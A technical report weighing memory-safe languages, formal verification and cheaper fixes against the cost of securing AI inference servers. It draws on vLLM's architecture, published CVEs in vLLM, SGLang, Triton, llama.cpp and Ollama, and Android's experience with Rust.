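# Memory-Safe Languages and Full Formal Verification for Securing AI Serving Software

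## The serving stack and the methods compared

A trained AI model is a large file of numerical weights. Other software loads those weights onto an accelerator (usually a GPU), passes in the user's text and returns the model's output. This software is called the serving stack, and it consists of the web front end, scheduler, inference engine, GPU kernels, driver, firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Most of it is written in Python, C++, CUDA and C, with some Rust. A flaw in the stack can expose the weights, other customers' prompts or the host machine.

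Many of the most dangerous flaws in C and C++ programs are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents these errors through its compiler and run-time checks. Formal verification goes further, using mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. Cheaper or partial measures include compiler hardening for existing C++, processors that check pointers in hardware, and proofs of a few chosen properties. These methods differ in cost and in how much code they can cover, so the practical question is which gives the most assurance for the money, and in which layer.

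### One request, layer by layer

vLLM, an open-source program, is a typical inference server: it accepts requests and runs a model on them. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a request arrives over HTTP at an API server process, which splits the text into tokens, loads any attached media and later streams the answer back. The API server sends the request through a socket to the engine core, the process that runs the scheduler. Each GPU has its own worker process, so a machine that spreads one model over four GPUs runs six processes: the API server, the engine core and four workers. All six are ordinary user-level programs, written largely in Python. vLLM also has an optional Rust replacement for the Python serving layer, which starts the Python engine as a separate process, as described in *Rust Frontend (experimental)*. The release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0* list further work on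 this replacement.

The scheduler mainly allocates GPU memory among requests. A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on "key" and "value" vectors computed for all the earlier ones. The server keeps these vectors in GPU memory, as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023), which introduced vLLM, gives a cache size of 800 KB per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or up to 1.6 GB for one request. Earlier servers reserved a contiguous block of memory for the longest answer a request might need, and much of it stayed empty.

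Kwon and colleagues borrowed their solution from operating systems, which divide memory into pages. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of equal size and gives each request a block table, which maps the request's logical blocks, numbered from 0, to whichever physical blocks were free. According to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a block holds 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. When a request finishes, its blocks return to a queue of free blocks for later requests to use.

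Requests can also share blocks. If two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM recognises the shared part by a hash of its tokens and reuses the blocks it has already filled. A reference count records how many live requests depend on each block, and when a request needs to write to a shared block, the manager copies the block first. This bookkeeping matters for security because, inside one worker process, the separation between tenants' conversations depends on the block tables and a few related indices. A tenant is a customer or user whose work shares the machine, the GPU or the model server.

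Once the scheduler has chosen a batch, the worker copies token numbers and block tables to the GPU and launches kernels, functions that run in parallel on many GPU threads. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's dialect of C++, or in Triton, a Python-like language that compiles to GPU code. *Crossing the Boundary*, a blog post on vLLM's internals, explains that control flow stays in Python while compiled C++ and CUDA handle the arithmetic. PyTorch, a library whose C++ runtime allocates arrays and dispatches kernels, sits between the two. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Here is a GIFT* that the CPU side mostly directs the computation without inspecting its content, and that most private data, including the KV cache, is on the GPU during serving.

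To allocate GPU memory or launch a kernel, the worker calls CUDA's user-space libraries, which call the kernel-mode driver. This driver runs with the host operating system's privileges and sets up the GPU's page tables (Lin, Yan et al., 2026, *GPUBreach*). These tables determine which GPU memory each process can access, so isolation between processes on the GPU depends on the driver. NVIDIA publishes the source code of one version of its kernel modules, the only version that works with Blackwell and later GPUs.

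Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), whose firmware takes over some initialisation and management tasks from the driver. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* describes using this firmware as the default wherever the hardware supports it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the driver places commands in a queue, the GSP fetches and executes them, and a second queue carries status messages back. The driver and the GSP therefore each have to parse data from the other. The whole stack runs on the host's operating-system kernel and, in a cloud, on the hypervisor that divides one physical machine among virtual ones.

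The sizes in the table below are not strictly comparable. Shi and colleagues counted lines in the serving frameworks. The Linux figure, from Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), covers the whole source tree. Leemhuis points out in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the tree consists of drivers. Any one server loads only a few of these drivers. The firmware figure, from Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, is in megabytes and covers several GPU generations.

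| Layer | Usual language | Privilege | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP front end and scheduler (vLLM) | Python, some Rust | user process | 146,000 lines for all of vLLM |
| Model definitions (Transformers library) | Python | user process | 615,000 lines |
| C++ runtime (PyTorch) | C++ and Python | user process | 2.4 million lines |
| GPU kernels | CUDA, Triton | user level on the GPU | partly inside the counts above |
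| GPU driver | C | host kernel mode | five kernel modules plus user-space libraries |
| GPU firmware | mostly C | privileged processor on the GPU | 62 MB of binary files |
| Host kernel | C | host kernel mode | 43 million lines (Linux 7.2) |
| Hypervisor | C | above all virtual machines | for KVM, inside the Linux count |

The upper layers of the serving stack grow fast. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues described a vLLM engine with 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 lines of C++ and CUDA.

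### Memory errors and what Rust excludes

Memory safety has two halves. A program is spatially safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it was given. This C++ fragment is not:

```cpp
int blocks[4];          // room for four block numbers
blocks[i] = value;      // i = 6 writes past the end
```

C++ does not check whether `i` is within the array's bounds. If both `i` and `value` come from a request, the sender can choose what number to write and how far from the array to write it.

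Temporal safety means that a program never uses memory after releasing it:

```cpp
Request* r = new Request();
delete r;               // the memory goes back to the allocator
r->finish();            // r still holds the old address
```

By the time the last line runs, the allocator may have reused the same memory for other data, such as another user's prompt.

Either error can let an attacker run code, because a program stores addresses of code among its data. The stack holds the address to which a function returns, and many C++ objects begin with a pointer to a table of their functions. An attacker who overwrites such an address, or fills a freed object's memory with a forged object, controls where the processor jumps next. Modern systems prevent data from being executed as code, so attackers chain together fragments of code already in the program, which is called return-oriented programming.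 The attacker then has all the rights of the compromised process. Those rights include access to the weights and every tenant's KV cache if the process is a GPU worker, and compromising the driver gives the attacker control of the whole machine. An error that only lets an attacker read memory can still leak prompts or keys.

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, and the compiler inserts code to free the value's memory where the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through a reference. The compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlive the value, or in which one part of the program could change the value while another holds an ordinary reference to it. A Rust version of the second fragment therefore does not compile. For spatial safety, Rust's arrays and slices carry their length, and the program checks an index before using it and stops if the index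 is out of range.

Some necessary operations do not fit these rules, such as following a raw pointer, writing to a hardware register or calling a function in another language. Rust allows them in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for memory safety. A serving stack needs such blocks wherever Rust code calls PyTorch or CUDA. The Rust compiler does not check the C++ code being called, and an overflow there can corrupt the Rust program's data because both share one address space. A Rust front end that runs the engine as a separate process avoids this problem, but the overflow can still give an attacker control of the engine.

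### An order of guarantees

The methods guarantee different things about the code they cover. The function that looks up a request's blocks in the KV cache is a convenient example for comparing them.

Mitigations leave the C++ in place and make its errors harder to exploit, for example by randomising memory addresses or adding bounds checks to the standard library. Those checks miss a bad index into a raw pointer, because a raw pointer doesn't record the length of the memory it points to. If the resulting write changes a neighbouring request's block number rather than a code address, defences against hijacked jumps won't detect it either.

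Memory safety eliminates that error. Rust enforces it in the language, and CHERI, a processor design whose pointers carry their bounds, enforces it largely in hardware. A bad index now stops the program, so a single malformed request might still bring down the server for every tenant.

A proof of the absence of run-time errors also excludes the crash, because it shows that the code never overflows, indexes out of bounds or reads uninitialised data. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, the paper on the original seL4 proof, illustrates the difference from testing with a fragment of C that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and y by x otherwise. Two tests are enough to run every line and take every branch, yet the program still divides by zero when x is −1 and y is 0, and when x is 0 and y is −1. A proof has to cover all inputs, so it cannot miss these cases. Errors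 of this class also occur in serving code, and the *v0.29.0* notes list several fixes for 32-bit integer overflows in GPU kernels. SPARK, a subset of Ada with its own provers, has a named level for this guarantee. Code that meets it can still contain a lookup that returns a valid block belonging to the wrong tenant.

To exclude that flaw, an engineer can prove a selected property, such as that no block ever appears in two tenants' tables. Kani, a verifier for Rust, uses bounded model checking, which automatically examines all program behaviours up to a fixed limit, such as a number of loop iterations. Verus, also for Rust, supports much fuller specifications. It passes its proof obligations to an SMT solver, a program that decides many logical formulas automatically. However, the ownership property doesn't cover the order of blocks, so the lookup could still return the right tenant's blocks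 in the wrong order and produce nonsense.

A proof of functional correctness shows that code does what its specification requires for every input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers used interactive theorem proving, in which people write the proof step by step and a proof assistant checks each step. The *seL4* paper concludes from this proof that the kernel has no buffer overflows, null-pointer accesses, code injection or arithmetic exceptions. It also considers the proof stronger than any guarantee a type-safe language can provide, because the proof establishes exactly how the kernel behaves, not only that it executes safely. But a specification can be flawed, and a correct implementation will still follow it, for example by sharing cached prefixes between tenants when the specification wrongly allows it.

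Proofs of isolation address part of this weakness by showing that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that these proofs combine with functional correctness, so they also hold for the running kernel. They do not rule out timing leaks, because the formal model of the processor omits time. They also assume that hardware behaves as documented, which is false under Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Hardware therefore stays in the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

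This order ranks the levels by strength, and a stronger level isn't necessarily more useful. For example, a complete proof of a 10,000-line component leaves PyTorch's 2.4 million lines unchanged. Levels can also be combined, so a Rust program may have proofs for one module and rely on mitigations where it calls C++.

### Assurance per engineering dollar

A fair comparison has to weigh strength against coverage and cost. Assurance per engineering dollar is the reduction in expected harm from flaws that a method brings, divided by what it costs to apply and maintain. For a given layer and period it can take the form

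A = (Σ pᵢ · hᵢ · rᵢ) / C

where pᵢ is the probability that a flaw of kind i causes an incident, hᵢ is the resulting loss, rᵢ is the share of that risk the method removes, and C is the total cost. Existing defences lower pᵢ, so the same method is worth less behind a good sandbox than without one.

Maintenance may well be the largest part of C in the upper layers. Shi and colleagues count 7,500 commits to vLLM in one year. With hardening flags, most such changes require only recompilation, whereas a change to verified code may require someone to repair the proof.

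The numerator is the number of flaws prevented, weighted by the harm they would have done. Nobody can observe this directly, and published work rarely reports it. Papers more often report lines proved, which measures coverage, or flaws found, which depends heavily on how bad the code was and includes bugs that no attacker could reach. A team that rewrites a media parser in Rust and finds no bugs in the old one may still prevent several over the next five years as new features are added. Another team might prove 5,000 lines of code that no outsider can reach and fix a dozen defects along the way, yet these fixes may not have prevented any attacks.

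Since direct observation is impossible, the case for each method rests on indirect evidence. Vulnerability records list real flaws, but only those that someone looked for and reported, so a closely studied project can look worse than a neglected one. Field data from companies that adopted Rust cover years of production, but those companies also changed their testing and choice of projects during that time. Prototypes and benchmarks measure slowdown and error detection precisely, but often on programs very different from an inference server. A demonstrated attack shows that a weakness can be exploited, but not how often anyone would exploit it. Case studies of verifiers tend to come from the tools' builders and from projects that succeeded. In trials of AI-written proofs, a proof checker can confirm the proof but not that the specification captures what people wanted. Cost estimates extrapolate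 from a few projects with unusually expert staff.

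## Vulnerability records of AI inference servers

Each flaw in the public vulnerability records has a CVE number, and most have a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do. The records for 2025 and 2026 cover seven well-known inference servers. vLLM and SGLang are written mostly in Python. NVIDIA develops TensorRT-LLM and Triton Inference Server, which has a C++ core and is unrelated to the Triton kernel language. LMDeploy comes from the InternLM project. Most users of Ollama, written in Go, and llama.cpp, written in C and C++, run models on their own machines.

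Most of the llama.cpp flaws are memory errors, whereas most of the SGLang flaws come from Python features that work as documented, and Python is already memory-safe.

### Memory errors below the Python code

A vLLM client can send a prompt as embeddings, the numerical vectors into which a model converts its tokens, instead of as text. The embeddings arrive as a serialised tensor, a PyTorch array packed into bytes. The tensor may be sparse, which means that it lists only the non-zero values and their positions. vLLM unpacks it and uses PyTorch to convert it to an ordinary dense array, and PyTorch's C++ code writes each value to its stated position. A malformed tensor could make the conversion write outside the array, which crashes the server and might let the sender run code. The advisory *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026), in the OSV database of open-source software flaws, traces this flaw (CVE-2025-62164)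 to PyTorch 2.8.0, which by default no longer checks that a sparse tensor is valid.

Rewriting vLLM in Rust would not have prevented the flaw, because the Rust code would have called the same C++ routine. A proof of vLLM's own code might have missed it too. A verifier for vLLM can't analyze PyTorch's code, so its users would have had to assume that PyTorch returns only valid tensors. The upgrade to PyTorch 2.8.0 would have made that assumption false without any change to the verified code. A bounds check inside PyTorch, or an explicit validity check in vLLM before the conversion, would have prevented the flaw. PyTorch has a setting that turns its checks back on.

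OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-22778, a vulnerability in vLLM's handling of images and video, to a combination of two faults. In one, when a client sent an invalid image, the Python imaging library raised an error whose text included a memory address, and vLLM returned that text to the client. Servers normally load code and data at random addresses so that an attacker has to guess them. The leaked address cut the number of guesses from about four billion to about eight.

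The second fault was in FFmpeg, a video-decoding library bundled with OpenCV, the C++ library that vLLM uses to decode videos. A JPEG 2000 image can reassign its colour channels, and FFmpeg's decoder applied the reassignment without comparing the channels' sizes. For a frame W pixels wide and H pixels high, it wrote W × H bytes of full-resolution brightness data into a buffer meant for colour data at half the width and half the height. The remaining 0.75 × W × H bytes went past the end of the buffer. By combining the two faults, a remote attacker could run commands on any affected server that offered a video model.

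A Rust front end that called the same decoder would have had the same vulnerability. Writing the decoder in Rust would have prevented it, and running the decoder in a sandboxed process would have limited the damage. One careless error message also removed most of the value of address randomisation, which shows how fragile that mitigation is. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes a similar leak in llama.cpp, where an out-of-bounds read could copy pointer values into the server's logs.

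### Parsers in C, C++ and Go

llama.cpp loads models from GGUF files, which state the number and size of the tensors they contain. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded an integer overflow in the function that reads these files: a size calculation wrapped around to a small number, so the program allocated too little memory and then accessed memory beyond it. The developers fixed it. Eight months later INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded another overflow in the same function, because the fix had overlooked some areas. A third, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), made a helper function report a tensor of exabytes as 4 MB. The tokenizer had its own heap overflow, from a mix-up of signed and unsigned numbers, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025).

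Rust would have stopped these programs at the bad memory access. But integers in optimised Rust builds also wrap around silently by default, so the programs would still have computed the wrong size. A proof that the function had no run-time errors would have ruled out the overflow throughout it, including in the calculations that the first fix missed.

llama.cpp's optional RPC server, which spreads a model over several machines, had another out-of-bounds write, CVE-2026-137567. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the server skipped its bounds check for tensors with no elements and that it has no built-in authentication. The record in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) makes clear that clients refer to the server's memory by raw address. A Rust port that kept this protocol would need unsafe blocks to follow those addresses,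 and the same mistake could recur there.

Ollama's flaw occurred in code written in Go, a memory-safe language. In *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the security company Cyera disclosed that a crafted model file could make Ollama read past a buffer and leak process memory, and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. The leaked memory could include API keys and users' conversations, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*. Go normally checks array bounds, but the code that converts a model to lower precision used Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses those checks, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning's *Critical CVE-2026-7482 'Bleeding Llama' in Ollama*. The loader also failed to check the sizes declared in the file against its actual contents.

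*Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a memory error that a new employee found in the inference server with a free static analysis tool. Triton's HTTP code reserved stack space in proportion to the number of pieces in which a request arrived, so a 3 MB request sent in tiny pieces could crash the server. NVIDIA moved the allocation to the heap and made the server return an error if the allocation failed. Safe Rust would have ruled out the original code because it offers no way to reserve a variable amount of stack space.

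Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes the other, a chain of three vulnerabilities. Triton's Python backend keeps internal messages in a shared memory region, and an error message disclosed the region's name. A separate feature lets clients register shared memory for fast data transfer, but Triton did not check that a region belonged to the client registering it. A client could therefore read and change the backend's private data through ordinary API calls. BeyondMachines, a security news site, lists one of the three CVEs as an out-of-bounds read. Bounds checks would not have prevented the initial access, though, because it stayed inside a region that Triton had let the client register. To rule out that access, a formal proof would have had to include the rule that clients may register only regions they created.

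### Pickle and the ShadowMQ pattern

An inference server with several processes has to pass Python objects between them. Many servers do this with pickle, Python's standard tool for turning objects into bytes and back, and send the bytes through ZeroMQ, a messaging library.

A JSON message contains only data, such as numbers, strings and lists, and the receiving program decides what to build from it, whereas a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions name a function and the arguments to pass to it, as Orca Security explains in its report on SGLang. The function can be anything Python can call, including one that runs operating-system commands. Pickle works this way so that a class can define how to rebuild its own objects. Python calls the function during unpacking, so inspecting the finished object is too late to prevent the call.

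Memory safety does not prevent this flaw. Python still checks every list index and never reuses the memory of a live object while it carries out an attacker's instructions. A port to Rust would probably have removed the flaw anyway, because Rust's usual serialisation libraries build only types that the programmer has declared. But that protection comes from the message format, and a Python program can get it by switching to JSON.

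In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled whatever arrived on an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Developers had copied files between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment crediting vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers.

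Because of this copying, several CVEs can stem from one design decision, so a count of CVEs overstates the number of independent mistakes. The pattern has also continued to appear since it was discovered. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw that affects LMCache, a cache layer used with vLLM, when its multiprocess server listens on a network address. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialisation.

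SGLang has had the most trouble with pickle. Orca's researcher reported two network flaws in February 2026: CVE-2026-3059, in the component that generates images and video, and CVE-2026-3060, in the component that can run a model's encoder separately. Both components opened a socket on every network interface and unpickled incoming bytes without authentication. The image and video component had a configuration field for restricting the address, but the code ignored it. Operators must switch these features on, so neither flaw affected a default text-only server. CVE-2026-3989, in a debugging script that replays saved crash data, is milder because an attacker has to get an operator to load a malicious file.

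CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, lists all three as fixed in SGLang 0.5.10. But in July it published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), about another unauthenticated socket that exposed pickle deserialization. SGLang's maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, but pickle was still on by default.

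### Cheap fixes for pickle

The simplest fix, a change of a few lines, is to make the socket listen only on the local machine by default. CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang did this, and Orca judged that this alone eliminated remote exploitation. A server that spans several machines can't rely on this fix, but a firewall can restrict the port to the machines that need it.

The next option is to authenticate messages. NVIDIA's first fix for TensorRT-LLM used an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key, which the receiver can check before it unpickles anything. This shuts out outsiders who lack the key, but a compromised worker that holds it can still run code on the others. The fix also has to cover every place where the software unpickles data. A year later, according to the security company Corgea, NVIDIA published two more pickle flaws in TensorRT-LLM, one in its MPI server,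 which handles messages between processes, and one in the loading of references to model weights.

Replacing pickle with a safe format removes the cause, and Meta did this with JSON and Modular with msgpack. CERT/CC's patch also introduced msgpack but fell back to pickle if a message failed to parse. Orca pointed out that any real pickle would fail to parse and so reach the fallback. A program that has to keep pickle can restrict which functions a message may name. NVIDIA did this with a list of permitted imports, which it later narrowed. SGLang instead used a list of forbidden imports, which is a poor substitute because it has to include every dangerous function. A CERT/CC note of July 2026 records a way around SGLang's list, CVE-2026-15969.

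None of these fixes requires a new language or a proof. Replacing pickle throughout SGLang is a larger job, since Orca counted more than 20 calls that load it, but restricting a socket takes very little time and removes nearly all of its remote risk. For this kind of flaw, a rewrite or proof is unlikely to remove as much risk for so little work.

### Injection, access control and exhaustion

Servers can also run data as code without pickle. Model files can carry a chat template, which formats a conversation as input for the model. SGLang's reranking endpoint rendered these templates with Jinja2, a template language that can run Python, and according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* it did so without a sandbox. A malicious model file could therefore run code on the server. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a filter function in SGLang that evaluates input as Python code. The affected versions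 begin with 0.5.10, the release that fixed Orca's three pickle flaws.

Other flaws occur because a program lacks a necessary rule. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address they could not reach directly. CERT/CC's July note describes an SGLang endpoint that accepted any image address in a request, which exposed internal services and local files. The same note reports that a remote attacker can start a transfer of all the model's weights if SGLang's operator sets no API keys, and this theft works even when the code runs as written. In Triton, CVE-2026-24207 let attackers bypass authentication, and Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* gives it a score of 9.8.

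The remaining class of vulnerability is denial of service. Ferris's *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an unauthenticated attacker exhaust vLLM's memory through its support for the Nemotron-VL model. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar flaw in LMDeploy, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026) describes one in Triton's handling of highly compressed data. Rust would not prevent any of these flaws, because a memory-safe program can still allocate too much memory.

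### Causes and what would have prevented them

The table sorts 25 vulnerabilities by cause.

| Cause | Vulnerability | Server | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | CVE-2025-62164 | vLLM | unchecked sparse tensor, write in PyTorch | OSV |
| Memory corruption | CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM | leaked address and video decoder overflow | OSV |
| Memory corruption | CVE-2025-23310 | Triton | stack allocation sized by the request | Trail of Bits |
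| Memory corruption | CVE-2025-23319 | Triton | no ownership check on shared memory | Wiz |
| Memory corruption | CVE-2026-7482 | Ollama | read past buffer through Go's `unsafe` | Cyera |
| Memory corruption | CVE-2025-53630 | llama.cpp | integer overflow in file parser | OSV |
| Memory corruption | CVE-2026-27940 | llama.cpp | same parser, incomplete fix | INCIBE |
| Memory corruption | CVE-2025-52566 | llama.cpp | signed/unsigned error in tokenizer | OSV |
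| Memory corruption | CVE-2026-137567 | llama.cpp | skipped bounds check in RPC server | Faisal |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2025-30165 | vLLM | pickle over ZeroMQ | Oligo Security |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2025-23254 | TensorRT-LLM | pickle over ZeroMQ | Oligo Security |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2025-33255 | TensorRT-LLM | unsafe deserialisation in MPI server | Corgea |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2026-24142 | TensorRT-LLM | pickled references to weights | Corgea |
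| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2026-3059 | SGLang | pickle in image and video generation | Orca Security |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2026-3060 | SGLang | pickle in separate encoder | Orca Security |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2026-3989 | SGLang | pickle in crash replay script | Orca Security |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CVE-2026-14890 | SGLang | pickle in expert-parallel backup | CERT/CC |
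| Template or command injection | CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang | template from model file runs code | Wiz |
| Template or command injection | CVE-2026-111391 | SGLang | filter evaluated as Python | OffSeq |
| Server-side request forgery | CVE-2026-15974 | SGLang | unrestricted image addresses | CERT/CC |
| Missing authentication | CVE-2026-15978 | SGLang | weight transfer without a key | CERT/CC |
| Missing authentication | CVE-2026-24207 | Triton | authentication bypass | Action1 |
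| Denial of service | CVE-2026-116177 | vLLM | memory exhaustion | Ferris |
| Denial of service | CVE-2026-137657 | LMDeploy | memory exhaustion | OffSeq |
| Denial of service | CVE-2026-24264 | Triton | highly compressed input | INCIBE |

Nine of the 25 vulnerabilities are classed as memory corruption. Memory safety would have stopped at most eight of them, since Triton's missing ownership check is a logic error. Preventing the two vLLM flaws would have required safe code in PyTorch and in the video decoder. Ollama's developers would have had to avoid `unsafe`, and preventing the llama.cpp RPC flaw would have required a different protocol. A straightforward rewrite of the server's own code in safe Rust would have prevented the other four, or 16% of the 25. Three of those four are in llama.cpp. None of the eight SGLang flaws is a memory error.

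The next table compares the methods by class. The last column gives the rule that a specification would need.

| Cause | Memory-safe language | Proof of no run-time errors | Rule needed for a functional proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | yes, where it covers the faulty code | yes, including integer overflow | every declared size matches the data received |
| Unsafe deserialisation | no | no | messages can build only listed types |
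| Template or command injection | no | no | text from requests and model files never runs as code |
| Server-side request forgery | no | no | the server contacts only permitted addresses |
| Missing authentication | no | no | every privileged call requires a valid credential |
| Denial of service | no for memory exhaustion | crashes, but not exhaustion | each request has a limit on memory and time |

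The rules in the last column are short, and most of the protection comes from writing them down and enforcing them in one place. A developer can add a check for a rule like "the server contacts only permitted addresses" in an afternoon. A proof then adds confidence that no code path bypasses the check. That proof is more useful in a program like SGLang, where unsafe calls are scattered over many files, but such a program also changes quickly and is hard to verify.

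### Limits of the record

Researchers look for vulnerabilities where they expect a reward. The Trail of Bits employee chose Triton partly because it was a target in Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with prizes, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes another Triton flaw from the contest. In March 2026 a second team, Antiproof, reported CVE-2026-3059 to SGLang's maintainers one day before Orca published the same flaw, so researchers can converge on one file and leave others unread.

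Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that a single piece of research revealed ten memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp. If all ten were added to the table as new entries, the memory corruption class would grow from 9 of 25 flaws (36%) to 19 of 35 (54%). Because one project can change the totals this much, the share of flaws that memory safety would prevent is better estimated for each server than for all of them together.

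Severity scores are also uncertain. Corgea reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored the two later TensorRT-LLM flaws at 9.8 each, while NVIDIA scored them at 7.5 and 6.3. According to The Hacker News (2025), one issuer scored the original Llama Stack flaw at 6.3 and another at 9.3. The two Triton flaws that Trail of Bits reported scored 9.8, although the finder tried and failed to turn the crash into code execution. Some flaws have no settled severity. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the national database has deferred its analysis of a llama.cpp flaw, and the bug report was closed automatically for lack of activity.

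Even a reliable score would not show how often attackers use a flaw. vLLM's video flaw scored 9.8, but CVELogic's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives it an estimated 0.06% chance of being exploited, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the official record, listed no known exploitation the day after publication. Orca likewise knew of no attacks on the SGLang flaws when it published them. These reports are weak evidence of safety, since victims may not notice an attack. heise online's *AI Tools*, which covered another set of Triton flaws, noted that administrators had no clear way to recognise a machine that attackers had already reached. Companies that run private serving software also rarely publish CVEs for it, so the record provides little information about the servers that hold the most valuable weights.

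## Field data on Rust in production

A list of CVEs shows how many flaws were reported but not how much code was free of them, so it isn't enough to calculate a flaw rate. A company that has shipped Rust for years can count both the flaws and the lines of code, as Google has done for Android.

### Android's flaws and development costs

Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019. By 2025 its developers were adding slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million, so Google describes the reduction as more than a thousandfold.

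Vander Stoep also compares how Rust and C++ changes fared during development. The comparison covers only changes by Android's platform developers, many of whom write both languages, and groups them by size. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and took about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes of similar size. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes.

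These ratios matter because a team that can write Rust with no more effort than C++ gets memory safety in new code for almost no extra work. But the charts have no units, so the size of the savings is unclear. Rust could prevent 3 rollbacks per 1,000 changes or 30, depending on whether developers roll back 4 or 40 of every 1,000 C++ changes. The figures also omit training and the time it takes to write a change before review. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains much of the improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024, so a team new to Rust may not see it immediately. Some of the C++ changes were presumably made to old, tangled services, where changes would need more revisions in any language.

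As Android's new code moved to memory-safe languages, the share of its vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google, which puts the industry norm at 70%. In 2025 the share dropped below 20%. Google reports that the absolute number has also been falling, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the smaller share is not simply the result of people finding more flaws of other kinds. Plenty of other security work remains. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single month's fixes.

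Memory errors made up 36% of the 25 inference-server flaws in the previous section, about half the industry norm. The upper layers of a serving stack are mostly Python, so Android's experience applies better to the C and C++ layers: the PyTorch runtime, the driver, the firmware and the host kernel.

### The near-miss in CrabbyAVIF

The one potential vulnerability, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that decodes AVIF images. OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025) attributes it to an incorrect bounds check that allowed access outside a buffer. Combined with other bugs, it could have let a remote attacker run code. Intruder lists its severity score as 8.1. The error was in unsafe Rust, and Google fixed it before any public release.

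Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have protected users anyway, because it places guard pages, which no program may access, around large allocations. The overflow hit a guard page and crashed the program instead of silently corrupting memory. Vander Stoep reports that this made the flaw impossible to exploit on devices with Scudo, although the crash report did not identify an overflow, which slowed the response.

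The decoder behind vLLM's video flaw had a similar overflow. Even a Rust version could contain one, because decoders often use unsafe blocks for speed or to share buffers with C code. A sandbox or hardened allocator would therefore still be useful.

### Testing the thousandfold claim

One flaw is a small sample. If flaws turn up independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of one is compatible with an expected count between about 0.025 and 5.6, at 95% confidence. Dividing by 5 million lines gives 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. The rate for C and C++ is 1,000, about 900 times the upper end of that range. The small sample alone therefore doesn't weaken the claim much.

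Bias is a bigger concern, starting with the baseline, which may be too high. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in "many" C and C++ components, such as media code. Media code processes untrusted files, so researchers search it intensively. The average across all of Android's C and C++ could be well below 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines.

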